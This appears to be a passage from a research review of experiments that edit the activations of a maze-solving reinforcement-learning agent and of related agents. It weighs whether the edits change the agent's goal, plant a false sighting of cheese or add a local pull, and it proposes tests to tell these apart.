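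One reader explained the top-right vector in the same way. Adding it makes the network detect a corridor to the corner that isn't there, while subtracting it removes a corridor that the network hadn't detected. Another reader was not convinced, because even if the edited layer represents only the corridor, the later layers presumably turn this into some general attraction to the top right, which subtracting the vector ought to reduce.

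The objection is reasonable, but it applies more strongly to Mini and colleagues' own suggestion that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner, which the vector increases. It would be odd if the vector could raise this priority but not lower it, whereas a corridor that is already missing can't be removed.

The failure of addition is still weak evidence by itself. The median probability of going towards the cheese was already 0.81, so in many mazes it had limited room to increase. The network also contains many rectifiers, so it can respond to a change in one direction and ignore the opposite change, regardless of what the signal represents.

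The asymmetry between adding and subtracting the cheese vector doesn't hold in every network. In the n = 6 network, Turner found that adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in seed 0, even though subtraction worked much as it did in the n = 5 network. The strength of the activation must also matter, because a clamp of +5.5 in channel 55 worked better than smaller values. The signal may be closer to evidence that cheese is at a certain place, with more evidence increasing the effect on later layers up to a point.

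The dependence on location is harder to explain away, because neither a ceiling nor a rectifier would make a general measure of desire stop working when the cheese is a few squares further along.

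## Evidence from later layers and other agents

The cheese-tracking channels mark a location, which the network converts into a direction for the mouse somewhere between the edited layer and the move probabilities. Two people have since studied how those later layers respond to real cheese, and others have tried similar edits on other agents that move around grids.

### From a place to a direction

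In July 2023, a participant in ARENA, an AI safety engineering training programme, published a study of the last convolutional layer of the same n = 5 network. The channel numbers in that layer do not correspond to those in the edited layer.

The researcher built two mazes that differed by a single wall. The route to the cheese began with a step up in one maze and a step right in the other. The researcher summed each channel's activations in both mazes and compared the totals. Channel 121 totaled 36.7 when the first step was up and 1.9 when it was right. Rotating both mazes gave six more cases. Channel 121 totaled 35.3 in the only one where the route began with a step up, and at most 10.4 in the other five.

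The cheese and the mouse were in the same places in both original mazes, so a channel that registered only the cheese's straight-line direction would have had nearly the same total in each. Channel 121 must also depend on the walls. But these mazes don't show that it depends on the whole route, since the extra wall might just have blocked one of the mouse's moves.

A larger test used 1,000 mazes of 25×25 squares with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region. The researcher put the mouse on a random square from which it could move up. When the channel's total was above 30, the route to the cheese almost always began with a step up. Nearly all the squares are below and to the left of the cheese, so its straight-line direction would hardly help to predict whether the route starts with a step up or right. This is evidence against the simplest version of the leaning account, at least when the cheese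 is in the region used in training.

Channel 121 has high values only around the mouse. At the edited layer the signal is at the cheese, so by the last convolution the network has converted it into a signal around the mouse about which way to go.

Channel 73 does for right what channel 121 does for up. The researcher took mazes where channel 73's total was above 30 with the mouse on the decision square, then checked where a step right led and whether it was the mouse's most probable move:

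| | Cheese in the top-right 5×5 | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right led to the cheese, mouse went right | 98% | 33% |
| Right led to the corner, mouse went right | 0% | 65% |
| Right led to the cheese, mouse went another way | 0% | 0% |
| Right led to the corner, mouse went another way | 2% | 2% |

The mouse went right 98% of the time in both columns. This took the mouse to the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, but when the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse ended up at the corner about twice as often as at the cheese. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the decision square is usually closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the training region.

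Channel 121 gave a similar result. With the cheese outside the training region and a total above 30, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes, usually away from the cheese. In every maze in this set, going up led to either the cheese or the corner. The signal therefore seems to follow a real route to one of the two, although the way back to the start in the bottom left would seldom begin with a step up anyway.

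### A biased conversion

The dense layers respond to a strong signal in channel 121 or 73 the same way wherever the cheese is. The bias arises earlier, in what activates these channels. The farther the cheese is from the corner, the less likely channel 121 is to indicate the route to the cheese. The researcher proposed that the network contains many components like this, each favoring a particular move, and that the final layers add up their contributions, so the mouse goes to the cheese or to the corner depending on which has more support.

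To test whether channel 121 causes upward moves, the researcher set it to zero in 1,000 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse rarely needs to go up. The success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The altered network reached the cheese where the original failed in 15.7% of mazes, and failed where the original succeeded in 3.5%. Both networks sample their moves at random, so some of these differences are due to chance, but chance alone would produce about as many new failures as new successes.

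Channel 121 therefore pushes the mouse up, but this doesn't show that the channel represents the corner as a goal. If the channel only represents "up", setting it to zero should make the mouse worse at reaching cheese in the top left, but the researcher didn't test this.

Other channels seem to push in other directions, such as 112 for left and 123 for down, but the researcher checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes. Setting the 16 most important channels to zero in one of the original mazes changed the move probabilities a lot, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Like the cheese's location, the direction signal is spread over many channels. Zero is also an unnatural value for some of these channels, such as channel 7, which never normally drops that low.

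An activation clamped in channel 55 has to go through the same conversion. If clamping near the corner switches on the direction channels for the route to the clamped position, but clamping far away leaves them indicating the route to the corner, retargeting would succeed and fail roughly where Mini and colleagues found that it does.

This link is an inference, because neither they nor the ARENA researcher reported what the direction channels do during an edit. Recording these channels at forks where the route first leads away from the target would help show whether the network follows the route or just favors moves in the target's direction.

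### Why the corner might survive training

The ARENA researcher guessed that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then to adjust for the cheese, and that training reached a perfect success rate before the corner habit disappeared.

Experiments with other maze agents make this plausible. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in 8×8 mazes. They then retrained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. To measure each agent's preferences, they put it in mazes with two objects, ran 100 trials for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

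The agents still favoured features of the first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features. Something similar could have happened to the mouse, if an early habit of going to the top right left it little pressure to learn anything else.

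The comparison isn't close, though, because Brown and Young rewarded the first goal in a separate stage, whereas Langosco's group trained the mouse in one stage with one reward. A corner is also a location, not a shape or a colour. Examining copies of the maze network saved during training would show more directly whether the attraction to the corner came first.

### Detecting the cheese and acting on it

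In 2024, a participant in a BlueDot Impact AI safety course studied the maze agent in a 15×15 maze with all the inner walls removed. Adding cheese changed the arrows near it but hardly affected those far away. Without cheese, the mouse clearly favoured the top right only near the edges of the room.

The researcher then trained probes, which are simple models that predict a particular fact from a network's activations, to detect whether a maze contained cheese. Given enough activations, the probes were almost perfectly accurate at most layers. They needed more than 50 activations at the two earlier residual blocks, but a single activation was enough for high accuracy at the layer that Turner's group edited. This fits with how easily the group found readable cheese channels there, although a probe can detect cheese without encoding its location.

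The researcher moved the mouse diagonally away from the cheese and compared the activations with and without cheese at each step. In the earlier layers, including the edited one, the difference hardly depended on where the mouse was. From the first residual block of the third IMPALA block onwards, the difference was larger when the mouse was close and had mostly faded by about four squares away. The change was sharpest in the dense layer that feeds the outputs.

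The network detects distant cheese, but its later layers respond to it much less. They may also respond much less when an experimenter edits the activations to mark a distant location.

The four-square range itself probably doesn't carry over to ordinary mazes. The game's mazes always have walls in certain squares of the grid, so an open room is unlike anything the network saw in training. An open room also can't test whether the mouse follows bends. The researcher didn't edit any activations, so the probes show what information is present but not how the network uses it.

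Probes have worked just as well on another maze agent. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a network that multiplies the outputs of two convolutions instead of using a rectifier, which makes it easier to trace mathematically which inputs produce a given output. They trained probes to detect cheese on one square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. The probes were about 99% accurate at the outputs of the residual blocks.

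That accuracy doesn't quite establish that the probes detect the cheese's location. None of the mazes had cheese on a square other than the one being probed, so a probe could have scored well by detecting whether the maze had any cheese at all. A better test would include mazes with cheese elsewhere and check that the probe gives a negative result for them.

Oozeer and colleagues also removed parts of the network's calculations and counted the steps it needed to solve 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps per run. Without the last convolutional layer, the agent still solved mazes but took longer. Keeping only two components for each of the layer's output channels restored its full performance. These experiments show that the agent needs little of that layer to find cheese. They support the claim that the cheese's location is easy to read, but they didn't test whether changing the cheese signal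 would send the agent to a different square.

### Keys that share channels

The maze agent had only one kind of object to find. A 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock and summarized in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studied an agent that seeks several kinds. This agent plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The student trained a smaller version of the IMPALA network, with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

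To test whether the network had separate channels for each object, the student put one object at the end of a T-shaped maze, recorded the network's activations along a fixed path, then swapped the object and compared the results. All four objects activated the same channels, but at different average levels. The averages rose and fell together along the path, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the later layers.

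If the level indicates which object to pursue, shifting it should change the agent's choice. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of its four arms, by adding the same number to every activation in a layer:

| Layer | Number added | Object collected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-stage convolution | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Fourth-stage convolution | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
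| Fourth-stage convolution | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second-stage convolution | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Second-stage convolution | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

The switch from blue to green is about as clean as this kind of result gets, but the others are less tidy. The red key requires a negative value in one layer and a positive value in another, and the student admits that it's hard to predict which value will lead to which object. Someone using this edit would have to find the right value by trial and error.

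The student's explanation is that the network uses strongly negative activations to mark places the agent still has to visit, and that these activations rise towards zero as the agent collects the objects there. Adding a positive number everywhere would then make the level look as though the agent has already picked up the blue key. This explanation doesn't account so easily for why a negative number should favour the red key, and the student was unsure about that.

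A second experiment supports the idea that these activations mark places. The student set the activations in three of the four arms to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm in 100% of tests. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the student shuffled the objects between them, so the edit affected locations rather than objects. Thirteen of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce the effect.

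This is a kind of retargeting that works by ruling places out, whereas the cheese edit adds an attraction to one place and leaves the rest of the maze alone. Zero is also within the normal range for these activations, unlike the +5.5 clamp in channel 55.

A third experiment most closely matches the cheese edit. The student clamped one location in a single channel and watched which arm of a forked maze the agent chose. Many clamps worked, but most needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The student therefore treats them as evidence about what the network's weights can respond to, not about how the network normally chooses a target. The same caution applies to the single-activation edit in the maze.

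The student also tried steering towards or away from particular objects with vectors like the cheese vector, but found this much less effective than adding a constant. A method that works on one Procgen agent may therefore need many changes to work on another, even when the two networks have similar designs.

The high success rates in Heist also come from an easier test than the mouse's. In a cross maze, the agent makes one important choice, at the centre, and then only has to continue along the arm. The experiment shows that an edit can change that choice without destroying the agent's ability to move around, but not that the edited agent could follow a long, winding route with several forks, where the edited mouse does badly.

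### Agents that resisted single edits

Attempts to retarget transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have gone less well. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, to retarget a five-million-parameter transformer that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers used probes to find representations of intermediate goals and tried to redirect the agent through them, with little success. They had more success changing the network's weights. By retraining only a few, they found small sets of weights that determine which rewards the agent pursues.

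The researchers concluded that the maze-solving agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that an experimenter can partly retarget, but no long-range reasoning that can be retargeted in the same way. A mouse that turns towards a nearby mark but won't go down a long side branch to reach a distant one would also fit that description. The agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* differs because it represents the route itself square by square, so an experimenter can edit the route as well as its destination.

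In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal in a grid written as text, and tried to change its moves. Their probes could locate the goal to within about two squares on average, even in 15×15 grids. If being able to read the goal's location from the model's activations were enough to show that those activations direct its moves, changing them should have changed where the model went.

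The test used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. It included only pairs in which no move was correct for both grids and the model had made a correct move in each. Activations from the model's run on one grid were then copied into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, provided the copied activations were those for the text of the grid or for the last token before the answer. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, as it should have.

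The success with all layers is unsurprising, because copying every layer's activations for the grid text is close to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer's activations just before the answer is close to copying the answer itself. The single-layer failures are more informative, but Arghal and colleagues tried only three layers individually, so another might have worked. They also copied activations at their natural strength, whereas Turner's group exaggerated those in channel 55.

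The difference between the two networks is probably due largely to their designs. A language model can copy information about the grid from one token to another in its early layers, so changing some tokens at a later layer leaves other copies intact. It also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that text may already contain the move. In the maze network, everything the later layers receive about the maze passes through the edited layer, so any remaining information about the real cheese must come from that layer's other activations.

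## Does the edit change a goal or a belief about the cheese?

Raising an activation in channel 55 might give the mouse a new destination, or it might make the network respond as if there were cheese on the marked square. Mini and colleagues' own wording supports both readings. They call the cheese-tracking channels goal representations and describe steering the agent through an "internal motivational API", an interface for controlling what it pursues. Their first write-up describes the same channels as "passing messages about where the cheese is", which sounds more like perception than motivation.

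### The exchange

One reader of that write-up, CatGoddess, in *All of CatGoddess's Comments + Replies*, asked why the group treated channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" and not as its belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would most obviously change that belief, so a channel that tracks the cheese is at least as likely to represent the belief as a motivation.

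Grietzer's main reason was that the channels aren't interchangeable. Channels 42 and 88, for example, both track the cheese, but they seem to start different computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. He called each channel a "perceptual gate" to one of these computations.

Clamping the channels one at a time would test this. If each channel opens a different gate, the successes should fall in different parts of the maze. The group noticed something like this pattern with channel 42, but channel 55 is the only one they scored by itself across many mazes.

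Turner added that he used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some area of the maze. When the maze contains cheese, that area moves with it. Channel 55 belongs to this circuit, so editing it changes part of the motivation. He expected this to feel odd at first. Any motivation must eventually reduce to simple operations that aren't themselves motivations, so someone looking at one of them can always ask where the motivation really is.

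Turner is right that part of a motivation needn't look like a desire, but his definition makes it hard to say where the motivation begins. The yellow pixels in the image are also inputs to the computation that attracts the mouse. Painting cheese onto a different square would redirect the mouse too, but few people would call that a change of motivation. The definition is also too broad to explain how the mouse gets to the marked square, because it covers anything that attracts the mouse there, whether or not the mouse can find a route.

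CatGoddess, a reader, accepted that motivation reduces to simple parts and that changing a belief about the cheese can redirect the mouse. But CatGoddess objected that if a system is smart enough and makes complicated enough plans, there will be no reliable way to work out which change to its beliefs would produce a given kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Some other part of the system might allow that control, and CatGoddess would call that part its values. A utility function is the classic example, although agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one.

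Turner agreed. He didn't think retargeting was a practical way to control artificial general intelligence, and said it wasn't what excited him most about the work. He wanted to understand how training builds motivational circuits, so people could design training to produce the goals they intend. He also hoped the results would lead to new ways of interpreting and steering AI systems.

### Why the mouse's moves don't settle it

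Let b be the square where the network represents the cheese, and d the square the mouse heads for. If the mouse's goal is always to reach the cheese, then d = b. Changing the belief means setting b to a new square x, which also changes d to x. Changing the goal means leaving b alone and setting d to x directly. In both cases, the mouse heads for x and makes the same moves.

A thermostat has the same ambiguity. The heater responds the same way whether someone turns the dial up by three degrees or makes the thermometer read three degrees too low.

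The two readings predict different behavior only if the agent can do something with the cheese's location other than go there. An agent that had learned to avoid cheese would move away from a location x if the edit made it believe the cheese was there, but toward x if the edit made x its destination. The maze agent was never rewarded for avoiding cheese, so this test isn't available.

The network's estimate of future reward might help a little in telling whether the edit changes a goal or a belief. If the later layers treat a clamped activation as evidence of cheese, the estimate should change much as it does when real cheese appears on that square. An activation that only steered the mouse needn't affect the estimate. The researchers mentioned unreleased work comparing this estimate with the mouse's moves, but their published results on edits cover only the moves.

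An agent with several possible targets looks more promising, because its beliefs about where objects are can stay fixed while its target changes. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies a Heist agent that collects keys of different colours. At the third-stage convolution, probes identified the object the agent should pursue next with 99.3% accuracy, but the direction of its next move with only 63.6%. In the second dense layer, the accuracies were 76.8% and 67.3%. The study concludes that the network first identifies a target and then works out how to reach it.

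Even so, the edits to that agent don't cleanly separate goals from beliefs. The student suggests that adding a constant makes the level look as if the agent has already collected the blue key. If so, the edit creates a false belief about the game and leaves the goal of collecting the keys in order unchanged. The student also warns that the edit may not work through the pathway the network normally uses to select a target.

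### Three accounts of the edited mouse

We can test how the edited mouse travels more easily than we can decide whether to call the edit a change of goal or of belief. Three plausible accounts of how the mouse travels predict different moves at three kinds of place: a fork on its default route to the top-right corner, a square deep in a side branch, and a square where it must first move away from the target to reach it.

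If the edited activations act as a goal pointer, the marked square becomes the destination and a general route-finder works out how to get there. At a fork on the default route, the mouse takes whichever branch leads to the target. Deep in a side branch, it keeps going as reliably as it does near the default route. It also follows the route when the corridors lead away from the target, because the route-finder uses the corridors and not the straight-line direction.

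If the edit creates a false sighting, the later layers respond to the mark as they would to real cheese on the same square. The mouse should therefore leave the default route for a mark near the corner, but often ignore one far away. When it is deep in a side branch, it should continue or turn around as it would for real cheese. If the route to the mark involves moving away from it, the mouse should still follow that route when the mark is near the corner, because training rewarded such journeys, but it may not when the mark is elsewhere.

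If the edit creates a local pull, the mouse keeps its default route to the corner but also prefers moves that bring it closer to the marked location in a straight line. This preference weakens with distance. At a fork, the mouse turns off only if the branch starts towards the mark and the pull outweighs the default. If it is deep in a branch but still far from the mark, it turns round. Where the route to the mark leads away from it, the pull favours the wrong move, so a stronger edit should make the mouse less likely to go the right way.

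### One small maze

The maze below is invented, but it follows the game's rules. Its side length is odd and it has no loops. Counting from 1, squares whose row and column are both odd are always open, and squares whose row and column are both even are always wall, as described in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*. Dots mark open squares and # marks walls.

```
. . . . . . C
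# # . # # # #
. . F # A . .
. # . # # # .
. # . # . # .
. # . # . # .
S # . . J . B
```

The mouse starts at S, and its default route to the corner, C, goes up through F. The side branch from F leads down, along the bottom through J and B, then up and round to A. A is only two squares to the right of F, but a wall blocks the way and the route takes 14 steps. At J, a short dead end leads up towards A and stops two squares below it.

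A is in the top-right 5×5 squares, where cheese could appear in training, and B is outside them. In a real maze this small, the mouse might well go to cheese at B. But to illustrate the false-sighting account, suppose that the mouse responds to cheese at B as weakly as it does to cheese in the bottom-right corner of a large maze.

Suppose also that at F the mouse is by default 9 times as likely to go up as down. With A marked, a step up and a step down both increase the straight-line distance to A from 2 squares to about 2.24. A local pull therefore favours neither, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 however strong the pull is. A stronger pull only makes the mouse more likely to bump into the wall on its right.

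With B marked, a step down reduces the distance from about 5.7 squares to 5, while a step up increases it to 6.4. A strong enough pull could now overcome the default and send the mouse down.

| Marked square | Mouse at | Goal pointer | False sighting | Local pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | Down | Down | Up, or into the wall |
| A | J | Right | Right | Up into the dead end, or back left |
| B | F | Down | Up | Down if the pull is strong enough, otherwise up |
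| B | J | Right | Probably right | Right |

The goal-pointer moves are correct in every row. Reaching only one mark would not be enough to show that the mouse has a goal pointer, because it could also reach A by responding to a false sighting or B by following a local pull. Only a goal pointer should reliably bring the mouse to both.

The last row can't show which of the three accounts is right. B is only two squares from J, and the unedited mouse sometimes goes to cheese when it is close, even if it ignores the same cheese from further away. So a mouse walking the last few steps to a mark is weak evidence for any of the accounts.

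An actual experiment would need a larger maze with the same kind of layout. In this one, the activation for A also covers part of the wall between A and F, so a clamp could not mark A precisely.

### Matching the predictions to the data

The table below shows what has been measured in each kind of place. It includes real cheese for comparison because the false-sighting account predicts that an edit will work about as well as real cheese on the same square.

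| Place | Edited mouse | Unedited mouse with real cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Fork on the default route | Replacing the channels changed the most probable move in 40% of mazes | Median probability of 0.81 for the move towards the cheese |
| Deep in a side branch | Path score of about 0.2 from 25 steps in | Arrival rates for one corner, but no scores by depth |
| Where the route first leads away from the target | No data | Indirect evidence from moved walls |

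The 40% figure shows that the cheese's represented location affects the network's move at forks. All three accounts predict this, so the figure does little to help choose between them. Mini and colleagues didn't report whether the new move led towards the new mark. They also measured the change at the fork where the routes to the original cheese and the corner split, and the route to the new mark might leave the default route somewhere else.

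The low scores deep in side branches are evidence against the goal-pointer explanation, unless the network finds the route to the mark but a separate attraction to the corner overrides it.

Both of the other accounts predict these failures, because the local pull fades with distance and real cheese far from the corner often doesn't attract the mouse.

The replacement experiments give some support to the same conclusion. In the paper's main example, the mouse went to the new location when the replacement activations marked cheese near the corner, but not when they marked it far from the corner. If the activations acted as a goal pointer and nothing competed with them, the mouse should have gone to the marked location in both cases.

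Results with real cheese give some reason to prefer the false sighting explanation to the local pull. Turner pointed out in the comments on Mini and colleagues' first write-up that "go to the top-right 5×5" can't be all the mouse learned, because reaching that region doesn't mean reaching the cheese. A pull that ignored walls wouldn't explain why the trained mouse finds the cheese there essentially every time, even when walls force it to take a detour. It also wouldn't explain why moving a single wall changed which direction channels were active, although the cheese's straight-line direction stayed the same.

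This doesn't rule out a local pull in the edited mouse, because the later layers might respond more crudely to an oversized clamp than to cheese. The group says the single-activation edit can attract the mouse to a location "nearby in the maze", which would fit either account.

The cheese vector is better evidence for the false sighting, because subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. But this doesn't show that adding a mark resembles adding cheese. Real cheese scored higher on average than any of the edits, so any false sighting the marks create is imperfect.

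The false-sighting explanation therefore fits best so far, but its main prediction is untested. Testing it would require scoring edits and real cheese on the same squares. The most useful squares are those where the correct move leads away from the target, because there the false-sighting and local-pull explanations predict different moves, even close to the corner. Running the edit at several strengths would also help, because if the mouse is responding to a local pull, a stronger edit should make the correct move less likely on those squares.
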